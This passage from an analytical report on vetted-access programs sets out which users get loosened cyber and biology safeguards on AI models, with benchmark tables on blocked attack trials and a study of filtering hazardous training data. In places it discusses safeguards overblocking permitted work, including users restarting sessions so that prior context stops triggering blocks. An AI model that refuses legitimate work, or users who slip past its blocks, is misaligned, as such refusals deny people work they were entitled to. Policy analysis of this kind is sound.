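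Automated admission produces larger groups because each additional check takes almost no work, whereas staff can manually review only a limited number of organizations. The groups are also more varied. Hand-picked partners tend to be big banks and established security firms, but an identity check can also admit a freelancer or the only maintainer of an open-source project. Results from such a group would be a better guide to how much safeguards hinder legitimate users in general.

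The same rules also admit people whose intentions and skill are less certain, because a passport proves only identity. If OpenAI admitted 5,000 people and 0.5% of them meant harm, 25 malicious users would have looser safeguards. A reviewer who instead picked 50 well-known organizations would probably admit none of those 25, but would also exclude nearly all of the 4,975 honest users. OpenAI tries to limit the damage with monitoring, legal attestations and, since September, mandatory hardware security keys for individual accounts.

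For a study of lost work, those 25 matter less than the many honest members who seldom need the access. An average across all members would hide large gains for a few, as with Fable's session figures, so researchers would need to know what members do, not just that they passed the check.

OpenAI also admits users broadly only to tiers well below the top of the program. The improved GPT-5.5-Cyber went to about 30 partners in June, and GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group within Red. The largest and most varied group of users is therefore in the tier where the model changes least, while the testers who could benefit most from looser refusals are in groups that OpenAI still hand-picks.

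## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: who applies and who is admitted

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program falls between Glasswing, whose members Anthropic chose itself, and OpenAI's program, which admits most members after an identity check. Security professionals have to apply, and those who want to do more with the model have to prove more. Each step affects who becomes a verified user, and therefore what researchers can learn by comparing verified users with standard users.

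### One level of access, then three

Until October 2026, the program had a single, free level of access that covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. One member published Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which gives examples of the newly permitted work: basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks that test an organization's defenses) and bug bounties (payments from companies to outsiders who report flaws). According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company aimed to decide within two business days and expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

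On October 6, Anthropic merged the program with Project Glasswing and split it into three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing members moved to the top tier and didn't need a new review for the models they already had.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
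| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, description of the work | Proof of an established offensive team or testing firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None; the US government takes part in each review |

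The proof required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A penetration testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalog. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. An in-house team has to document its employer's security program, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also has to show certifications, published work or a redacted report.

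Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and damage in the physical world.

Freelance penetration testers gained access to a stronger model in October but probably lost some permissions. The old program allowed individuals to do basic penetration testing, but the new one allows only organizations to do it. Existing members keep their old terms on the models they already used, so a freelancer may have to choose between an older Opus model with looser restrictions and Mythos with tighter ones. A study that treats "verified" as one condition throughout 2026 would miss this change in permissions.

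### What each tier unblocks

Anthropic measured the difference between the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multistage cyberattacks. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of 10 challenges five times under each tier's safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*). Todd also reports the Red Team result in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

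| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Opus 5.5 succeeded as often without safeguards as it did under Red Team Access. On these tasks, the safeguards lower the success rate by 68 percentage points for standard users, by 60 for users with Defense Access, and not at all for red teams. The model and the tasks were the same throughout, so the safeguards are the only plausible cause of gaps this large.

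The size of the loss on other attacks is less certain, because there were only 10 challenges. If the five attempts at a challenge tend to succeed or fail together, the 50 trials are worth little more than 10, and the standard error of the 68% is about:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 10) ≈ 15 points

The test also doesn't cover the work most defenders do. Anthropic designed Defense Access for tasks such as malware analysis, not for carrying out attacks. The 46 blocks show that the tier enforces this limit, but not how much a malware analyst gains by joining. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish the same table for defensive tasks.

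The timing of a block also matters. Standard users hit a block at the first prompt and could switch tools immediately, but Defense Access users could hit one partway through a task, after they had already put time into it.

### From the first block to working access

Most applicants come to the program after a safeguard blocks their work. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers using Claude Code had to restart sessions because earlier material in the conversation kept triggering the safeguards. Some blocked users will switch to another tool or give up on the task instead of applying.

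The blocks also lead people who don't do offensive work to apply. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes a block on Opus 5.5 during a session with no offensive purpose, and earlier blocks while tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Such cases may have become more common in late September, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with a temporarily wider safety margin. If so, the mix of applicants in the autumn differed from the mix in April.

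Next, a user has to hear about the program. The block message that Helton received in April named the program and linked to the application form. The notice that van de Meer received in September named the fallback model and linked to a help article, but didn't mention the program. A small change in wording like this could noticeably affect who applies. In a company, only administrators can submit an application, so the employee who sees the notice also has to persuade one.

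Applicants need a paid plan, and individuals also need a government-issued photo ID. Van de Meer also filled in a form describing the intended work and supplied a blog and public profiles as evidence.

Data retention probably deters some firms from applying. Anthropic requires members to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, which a firm may have promised its clients not to allow. Organizations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it in the program. Others may benefit from Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero retention with automated monitoring (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Anthropic has not yet made that system generally available.

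The eligibility rules also limit who gets access and how much. Individuals can't get more than Defense Access, however skilled they are. Anthropic may also turn down organizations because of the legal environment they work in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some of these organizations probably do a great deal of the work that the safeguards block. Leaving them out would make the average loss among verified users an underestimate for the whole profession.

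Approval alone doesn't always give people access. On Enterprise plans and in the API, an administrator still has to assign the program to particular roles or workspaces. Customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud wait about five more business days. A study that dates verification from the approval email would count some users as verified while they still have all the standard blocks.

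By default, approval covers only work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. To test a client's systems, a penetration testing firm needs to submit a separate application for each service, which takes about another week. In the meantime, the firm may have Red Team Access but be unable to use it for its main business.

Fully approved users still run into blocks. Anthropic warns them to expect some on permitted work, and its September approval email included a form for reporting these blocks.

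If half the people dropped out at each of five steps after the first block, only about 3% would remain. The real share is unknown because Anthropic's guide to the program gives no numbers for applications or refusals. Those who remain are likely to be unusually persistent and to have unusually good documentation, which biases a simple comparison with standard users.

### The program's own burdens

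Verified users must meet security requirements that standard users don't. All members need multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at login. Red teams also need background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Many large companies already have these controls, but a small testing firm may have to buy and set them up.

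These burdens reduce the measured benefit of access:

measured gain = loss from the full safeguards − loss from remaining blocks − burdens of the program

Suppose a freelancer loses two hours a month to the safeguards, and verification would reduce this to half an hour. The application and new login hardware take six hours. Over the first three months, an otherwise identical standard user would lose six hours to the safeguards, but the measured gain from verification would be 6 − 1.5 − 6 = −1.5 hours. Someone who looked only at this result might conclude that the safeguards took no time from the freelancer. Over a year, the gain would be 24 − 6 − 6 = 12 hours.

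A rule change on December 15, 2026 could help separate the burden of access controls from the effect of blocked requests. From that day, Defense Access requires stronger, phishing-resistant authentication, and members can no longer use API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model. If the safeguards stay the same, a drop in members' output around that date would reflect the burden of the new controls. But Anthropic recommends switching early, so some of the disruption will come before the deadline.

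A firm that spends 40 hours applying presumably expects at least 40 hours' worth of benefit. The effort of applying could therefore set a lower limit on how much applicants think they lose when safeguards block their work, if they apply for the sake of that work. Security vendors also have other reasons to apply.

### What members have announced

Lyrie.ai, IRONSCALES and MIND were the first members to announce their admission, in May. AppSec Santa called this first cohort tiny. Several other security vendors have since published announcements, but the four described here include no measurements of the effect of access.

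Cycode says that verified access strengthens its whole platform, especially the part that checks whether a flaw is exploitable. It gives no performance figures from before or after it gained access.

Mondoo's announcement has the most impressive numbers: 60% fewer open vulnerabilities, fixes in under 16 days and remediation about 10 times faster than by hand. But in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, Münch presents these as results the company already had, so we can't use them to measure what access added. Münch describes access as a way to protect and sharpen the research behind those results.

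Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that ArmorCode's platform handles more than 300 billion security findings a year. Most of this data would presumably pass through the platform without Claude. The article describes ArmorCode's use of the access as still planned.

Escape names a specific discovery, an authorization flaw in the login software Keycloak, but it disclosed the flaw the month before it announced its admission. It also joined OpenAI's program the same month, and its product divides work among models from several developers, so even a sudden rise in its findings would be hard to attribute to Anthropic's program.

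These companies have a commercial reason to announce their admission. Münch tells potential buyers that Anthropic's approval is a useful independent signal about a security vendor. Lagonsin notes that vendors are under pressure to show that AI makes their products more accurate. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* also promotes the company's own report on how the industry uses the program. A vendor may therefore apply partly for the publicity, so the effort it puts into applying is weaker evidence of how much the blocks hurt it.

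The announcements are still useful evidence of which tasks the safeguards interrupt. The vendors independently mention exploitability (whether an attacker could really use a flaw), which matches Anthropic's description of dual-use work. But a hospital's security team or a volunteer maintainer has little reason to put out a press release, so the public evidence heavily overrepresents companies that sell security.

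The larger numbers in the news come from Glasswing. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners and covers organizations with access to Mythos, not those in the original verification program.

### Comparisons the rules make possible

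Anthropic's records would allow better comparisons than the announcements do, because the rules give similar applicants different access.

One comparison is between firms that have access and applicants still waiting because high demand has pushed Red Team reviews beyond the two-week target. Both groups wanted access, which removes an important difference between verified and standard users. The comparison works if a firm's waiting time is unrelated to how well it would do with the model.

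That assumption is questionable because evidence that Anthropic can check independently speeds up a review, so well-organized firms may be admitted sooner. The earliest applicants may also have been the firms losing the most work to blocks. Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing firms that applied in the same week with similar evidence. They should use each firm's first application date, because firms that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days and would otherwise look like late applicants.

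Many of the waiting firms would already have Defense Access, because Anthropic grants it to qualifying firms during a Red Team review. The comparison would then measure the difference between Defense and Red Team Access, not the full loss to standard users. On CyScenarioBench, completed trials rose from 4 with Defense Access to 34 with Red Team Access.

The one-year business registration requirement allows another comparison. A testing firm that registered 13 months ago is probably much like one that registered 11 months ago, but only the older firm can qualify by this route. Comparing cases just above and below a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that firms can't choose which side they are on.

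Firms can get around this cutoff fairly easily. The younger firm can wait a month and apply again, or qualify through a CVE credit instead. Researchers should therefore group firms by their age on the day the rule took effect, when it was too late to register earlier, and keep those groups fixed. The cutoff would affect access only until the younger firms reached their first anniversary. There may also be too few firms near the cutoff for a precise estimate, and the 75-user cap limits how many testers each one adds.

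Comparing the same team before and after approval is easier, since its people and their skills stay largely the same. This assumes that the team would otherwise have carried on as before, but a team that expects a decision within days may put off its blocked tasks. If it normally confirms 10 flaws a week but postpones four from the week before approval to the week after, its output seems to more than double, from 6 to 14, although the average is still 10. Leaving out the weeks on either side of approval would help.

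The models can change too. Anthropic says the old program covered Opus models only up to Opus 5, so an approval in late September may not have lifted the blocks on Opus 5.5 that had led someone like van de Meer to apply. In October, the new tiers loosened safeguards on Opus 5.5 and gave access to Mythos at the same time.

The best comparison may be between customers of different cloud providers. In July, customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI couldn't join the program. By late September, according to van de Meer, Google Cloud customers could apply, but Bedrock customers still couldn't. As with the August biology update, researchers could use this gap for a difference-in-differences comparison of security teams on the two services.

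Determined teams on Bedrock could still open an account directly with Anthropic or join a rival's program. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes failing to get through OpenAI's verification, gaining Anthropic's approval and leaving ChatGPT for Claude. Researchers should therefore group teams by the cloud they used in July, even if they later moved. This would estimate the effect of being allowed to apply, which is much smaller than the effect of access. If 5% of Google's customers joined and each got 20% more done, average output across all its customers would rise by only 1%.

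## Vetted access for biomedical researchers

Biomedical programs have produced little finished work to count because biological results are slow to confirm. A security team can often confirm a flaw within minutes by running an exploit, but a biologist who designs a protein with the same company's model has to wait weeks for a laboratory to make and test it, and may need years to learn whether it leads to a drug. Most of the evidence on how much safeguards hinder biomedical researchers comes from tests of models on single tasks, and the measured loss ranges from large to almost nothing.

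### Five programs

| Program | Who can get access | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers in dual-use areas |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations with a biology research purpose | OpenAI's mainline models for approved work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Vetted research organizations | A separate model for life sciences |
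| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of biodefense tools | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and help with launching products |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences professionals who pass vetting | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Institutions request an application to its Special Access Program from their account representative, so a laboratory without a service agreement can't apply. OpenAI then reviews biosafety, security and the intended use.

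Trusted Access for Biology Research permits a wide range of work, including vaccine and drug development, clinical work, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. But members may use it only for the activities in their approved application. OpenAI asks applicants to attest that they have controls against misuse by their own staff and a named person in charge of those controls. Members must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the terms. A large drug company probably already has staff to handle these requirements, but a three-person startup may not.

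GPT-Rosalind's first customers, in April 2026, included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. Because GPT-Rosalind is a separate model, it is less suited to isolating the effect of safeguards than Trusted Access for Biology Research.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the program's first partners. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to speed up vaccine development. At the launch, the partners described only what they planned to do. The value of such work will be especially hard to measure, because much of it appears only during an outbreak.

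Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September 1. At that time, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic was inviting life sciences researchers to apply for access to its advanced models. The program covers professional research and development and leaves safeguards in other areas, such as cybersecurity, in place. It also loosens biology safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, which suggests that the safeguards on those models can also block unverified biologists.

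Data retention may deter companies with unpublished drug candidates even more than it deters security firms, because Anthropic mentions no exemption for biologists like the one some members of the Cyber Verification Program have.

### What Opus can already do

Fable passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research. The restriction affects ordinary medicine because drug research often starts with something harmful. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A chemist taking the same approach today would ask questions that look like toxin research.

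How much that chemist loses depends on how well Opus does the job, and it does some routine laboratory work well enough. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw instrument files for one compound. One file came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which checks a molecule's structure, and the other from a purity test. Opus 5 returned the results in 23 and 19 minutes. It calculated the purity as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

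One sample can't establish how reliable Opus is, but it suggests that a chemist can do this kind of analysis without Mythos. Larger losses are more likely in work where the model has to come up with something new.

### A large gap for hypotheses

The largest published gap is from June, when Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models in about 80% of blind comparisons. That rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred hypotheses were.

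Suppose scientists could score each hypothesis out of 100, and both models' scores varied around their averages in the usual bell-shaped way. Then:

share preferring Mythos = Φ(gap ÷ (√2 × spread))

Here, the gap is the difference between the two averages, the spread is the standard deviation of each model's scores, and Φ converts the result into a probability. A gap of 6 points is enough for an 80% preference if the spread is 5 points, but a gap of 24 is needed if the spread is 20. An 80% preference can therefore reflect either a minor or a serious loss.

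The scientists also judged the hypotheses by reading them. Someone would have to run the experiments to find out whether the preferred ones are true more often.

### A small gap for protein binders

A binder is a protein designed to attach to a target molecule in the body, which is how many drugs work. On Anthropic's binder design benchmark in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, and the older Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%.

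An earlier experiment helps explain why the gap is so small. In August, Anthropic published laboratory results for binders that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 had designed. Each model first worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session. Mythos Preview then worked on each target in a separate 24-hour session. With 30 designs for each target, the published hit rates imply these counts:

| Model and method | Designs tested | Binders | Hit rate |
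|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |

The first two rows differ by 4.1 points. If each design were an independent trial, the standard error of that difference would be:

√(0.226 × 0.774 / 390 + 0.267 × 0.733 / 390) ≈ 3.1 points

The gap is therefore small enough to be due to chance. Working on one target at a time raised Mythos Preview's rate by another 8.4 points, twice the difference between the models. Some of that increase may come from the two targets added for the separate sessions, or from the computing budget, which was more than twice as large per target. Even so, a biologist may gain more from a better method or more computing power than from a better model.

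Both models designed their binders with the same specialized, publicly available tools, which generate protein structures and predict how they fold. The language model selects the tools, the order in which to use them, and the designs to keep. Since the tools do much of the difficult work, a weaker language model can perform nearly as well as a stronger one. Writing a hypothesis depends more on the language model's knowledge and judgment, so the performance gap could plausibly be larger there.

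The two results also compare different models. The 80% figure compares Mythos 5 with the Opus-class models available in June, while the November benchmark includes Opus 5.5. A biologist who could use Opus 5.5 freely would probably lose less than the June figure suggests.

Averages can also hide cases where the weaker model does better. Opus 4.8 designed working binders for TNFα, a protein that causes inflammation and is the target of the drug Humira. Mythos Preview failed on this target, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

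The November figures are still a poor estimate of what standard users lose, because Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without safeguards. The 2.5-point gap applies to a biologist who has verified access to Opus but not Mythos. If the safeguards blocked half of an unverified biologist's binder projects and those scored zero, the average score would fall to 41.3%, about 44 points below Mythos 5.2. Nearly all of that gap would come from the blocked projects rather than the difference in ability.

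### The near-50% hit rate

Anthropic reported in September that nearly half of the binders Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. The model used open-source design and folding tools. Two outside organizations tested the designs, so Anthropic is unlikely to have misjudged which ones worked, but the comparison with typical projects is much weaker.

In the August report, Anthropic derived the 10–15% from Proteinbase, a public collection of protein designs that people had made for different targets, with different budgets. Anthropic reports in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) that the computing limit in the August experiment was $10,000 per target, and acknowledges that the vast majority of protein designers don't have such resources. The model started from a detailed prompt on protein design, about 30,000 tokens long, and Anthropic's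 staff gave it no scientific guidance after that.

A comparison on a single target is fairer. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's designs, had run a design competition for the protein RBX1. The entrants' hit rate was 3.7%, while Mythos Preview reached 40% when it worked on RBX1 alone. Differences between targets can't explain this gap, though the budgets may have differed.

The choice of targets could explain much of the rise in hit rate from 35.1% for Mythos Preview to nearly 50% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview produced only one binder across its three hardest targets. Without them, its hit rate would have been 157 out of 360, or about 44%. Mythos 5.1's results of nearly 50% in September and 79.1% on the November benchmark also differ too much to be treated as the same measurement.

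The September result is still good evidence that Mythos 5.1 can run a demanding design project with little help. But the comparison is with past practice, which a standard user can also improve on by using Opus. Without an Opus result on the same 12 targets, the near-50% rate can't be used to estimate how much the safeguards hold back legitimate users.

### The tenfold speed-up

In June, Anthropic also claimed that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug discovery about ten times faster. According to HLTH (2026), researchers achieved this speedup using the model during testing and early deployment.

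The size of any speed-up depends on the baseline. In the chemistry test with Opus 5, both analyses were ready within 25 minutes. Anthropic estimates that a chemist normally spends half an hour to an hour on such an analysis, which would make Opus at most about twice as fast. Opus was more than 200 times faster than the contract laboratory, whose full report arrived four days after the first measurement, but much of that time was waiting. The laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work for an NMR spectrum.

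A tenfold gain in one stage also has a limited effect on the whole project. If a stage takes up a share f of the total time T and becomes ten times faster, the new total is:

T × (1 − f + f/10)

OpenAI estimates that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a target to US approval, according to Axios. If a drug takes 12 years, including one year of design, making design ten times faster reduces the total to 11.1 years. Anthropic attributes many of the delays to policy and operations, and describes binder design as only the first step toward a drug.

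For a company with hundreds of projects, saving 11 months on each would still be valuable. But a biologist without Mythos would lose all 11 months only if Opus saved no time.

### Why finished work is hard to compare

The strongest evidence about safeguards would come from comparing the results of laboratories with verified access and those with standard access over time. In biology, those results have to be tested in the laboratory. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, describes real laboratory work as the final test and expects it to remain so for a while.

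A laboratory's testing capacity can hide the benefit of access. A laboratory that can test 30 protein designs a month will test 30 whether its model proposes 100 or 1,000, so access to Mythos makes a visible difference only if the 30 chosen designs are better. A security team faces a similar limit when it has no time to fix flaws, but researchers can still count the flaws it has confirmed, whereas untested protein designs are only predictions.

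The model can also change during the delay before a result arrives. A drug project that started with Mythos 5 in June may well have switched model versions twice before its first animal study, so researchers would struggle to tell which model, under which safeguards, contributed to the result.

The third difficulty is that biologists rarely repeat a task often enough for good statistics. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many attempts in each group:

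n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With the hit rates of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, that comes to about 1,700 designs per group. Comparing drug approvals would be even less practical. According to Axios, about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved, and detecting an increase from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 drugs per group.

The organizations that have worked most closely with Anthropic are far too few for a natural experiment. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organizations, ranging from Bristol Myers Squibb to much smaller biotechnology companies. Anthropic's scientists took part, so a partner that did well may have benefited from their help as much as from the model.

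Binder design is probably the best place to look for a measurable effect, because a laboratory can test many designs in weeks. In September, Anthropic and Adaptyv Bio announced a design competition with laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. If the organizers randomly assigned entrants to Mythos or Opus, they could test 1,700 designs from each group and have some left over. They would need more designs if some entrants were much better than others, since designs from the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The result would apply only to binders.

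For slower work, researchers could use earlier milestones, such as how long a team takes to get from a hypothesis to its first decisive experiment. Standard users for such a study may be easy to find, since Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted Claude seats for scientists for one year. Researchers could compare those who later apply for verification with similar scientists still waiting for a decision, as long as both groups keep the same subsidies.

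### The dispute over biology restrictions

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Fable's launch in June led to a backlash over the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions. An anonymous biologist made the most detailed case against broad blocking in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux. Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI developers, sponsored the post, and the biologist cites the company's essays in support.

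The biologist argues that because all technology is dual-use, anyone who wants to restrict a new tool should have to show that it disproportionately helps attackers. The biologist warns that if governments copied Fable's launch settings, people would be blocked from asking about their own health or coursework, and that strict rules could delay treatments that might save millions of lives. The biologist also argues that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, so dangerous abilities should emerge gradually enough for society to respond.

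Anthropic addressed much of the complaint about health and coursework when it updated the classifier in August. The argument from slow experiments is still relevant to professional research, but it weakens part of the biologist's case. If slow experiments hold medicine back, then losing access to a more capable model delays medicine less. AI could still save many lives through modest gains that add up over decades, but in that case a few months of strict blocking would do limited harm, though permanent blocking would be much worse.

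I find the biologist's criticism of the evidence more convincing.

Anthropic doesn't publish the contents of its biological risk tests, so outsiders can't check them. The biologist instead examined a public Anthropic biology benchmark and reported several apparent errors, including a question about a human organ that used data from mouse genes. These apparent errors make it harder to trust the unpublished tests, though they don't prove that those tests are poor, and the biologist admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken.

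People who worry more about the risks have a similar complaint. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, objects that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence. The reviewers call for independent checks and want Anthropic to either give the model more computing power during tests or justify the current level. More computing power could reveal dangerous abilities that the current tests miss, so better evidence might support stricter safeguards as easily as looser ones.

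As in cybersecurity, the case for restrictions is that a user's intent can be hard to determine. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

Many biosecurity specialists favor tiered access, which depends on both the risk of the request and the legitimacy of the person making it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a framework for such access in January 2026, and the BioTIER paper also supports it. Under such a system, anyone might get help with a blood test, while only a laboratory with proper oversight would get help with a dangerous virus.

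An invented example shows why vetted access could be better than blocking everyone or no one. Suppose 1,000 laboratories would each gain $50,000 a year from looser safeguards, or $50 million in total. If opening the model to everyone created a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, twice the benefit. If admitting only vetted laboratories reduced that chance to 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would fall to $10 million a year, and access would be worth the risk. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the argument for tiered access depends on vetting working well.

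Vetting probably works better against individuals than against governments, since a state weapons program could operate through a respectable institute with all the right documents. A small honest laboratory might also be rejected because it has no security officer, so tiered access resolves the complaint about lost medical research only if small laboratories can realistically get in. Companies could help by letting a university or hospital handle security and oversight for many small teams.

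## Models trained without hazardous material

Most vetted access programs remove refusals or classifiers from a model that already has the relevant knowledge. But if a developer leaves virology papers out of the training data, vetted access doesn't help a virologist, because the model never learned what those papers contain.

Comparing verified and standard users can't detect capabilities lost by leaving hazardous material out of training. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so both lack the same knowledge, and the gap between their scores doesn't include that loss. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading developers already do some basic filtering of training data, so every comparison so far may have missed part of the burden on legitimate users.

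Developers can train a model further for verified users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and this may restore some missing knowledge. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites evidence that a model may learn less from material added after the main training than from material included from the start.

### Lifting a restriction and restoring knowledge

Suppose a developer trains one model with virology papers and another without them, then scores both on a vaccine laboratory's tasks, with safeguards on and off. The numbers are invented:

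| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Papers left out | 50 | 60 |
| Papers included | 52 | 80 |

If the public model lacks the papers, vetted access raises the laboratory's score from 50 to 60. Protection against misuse lowers the score by 30 points in total, but a researcher would conclude from this comparison that it lowers the score by only 10. Adding the papers but keeping the safeguards would raise the score by only 2 points, because the classifiers would still block most of the questions that the papers help to answer. To separate the two losses, researchers need to vary the training material and the safeguards independently.

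### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a rare comparison of a large commercial model with and without hazardous training material. It announced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and released its weights in November. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so Moonshot had a strong reason to limit what the model learned.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more late-stage training. According to Maier's summary of the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot scaled up this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It removed both but kept general coding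 tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test of exploit development. The model gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the program's defenses switched on. The targets include the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers.

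The released model solved 81% of the tasks. The 90.5% score belongs to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, that Moonshot had trained without removing the security material. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds scores for Kimi K3 and for a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks:

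| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro checkpoint with security material | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

On that reading, removing the material cost the model two tasks. If the two versions' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.905 × 0.095 / 21 + 0.810 × 0.190 / 21) ≈ 10.7 points

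Both versions attempted the same tasks, which probably reduces this error, but a difference of two tasks could still easily be due to chance. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is much too large to be due to chance.

Removing the security data therefore left most of the new offensive skill intact. Much of that skill probably comes from general coding practice, since writing an exploit takes the same close understanding of a program as debugging does. But K3.1 Pro had still learned some of the material, because Moonshot built it on K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and removed security data only from the later stages of training.

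The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model independently and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. A penetration tester whom Fable blocks may therefore be able to do much of the same work with a downloaded model, if their employer allows it.

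The effect on defensive work is unknown because the published comparison covers only exploit writing. The removed material may also have taught the model to recognize malware or explain why a piece of code is unsafe, in which case defenders could have lost more than attackers. The effect on ordinary coding is also unknown, because Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for the released model but none for the other checkpoint. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. It could test how much of that benefit remains by running both checkpoints on such code.

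### Experiments with matched models

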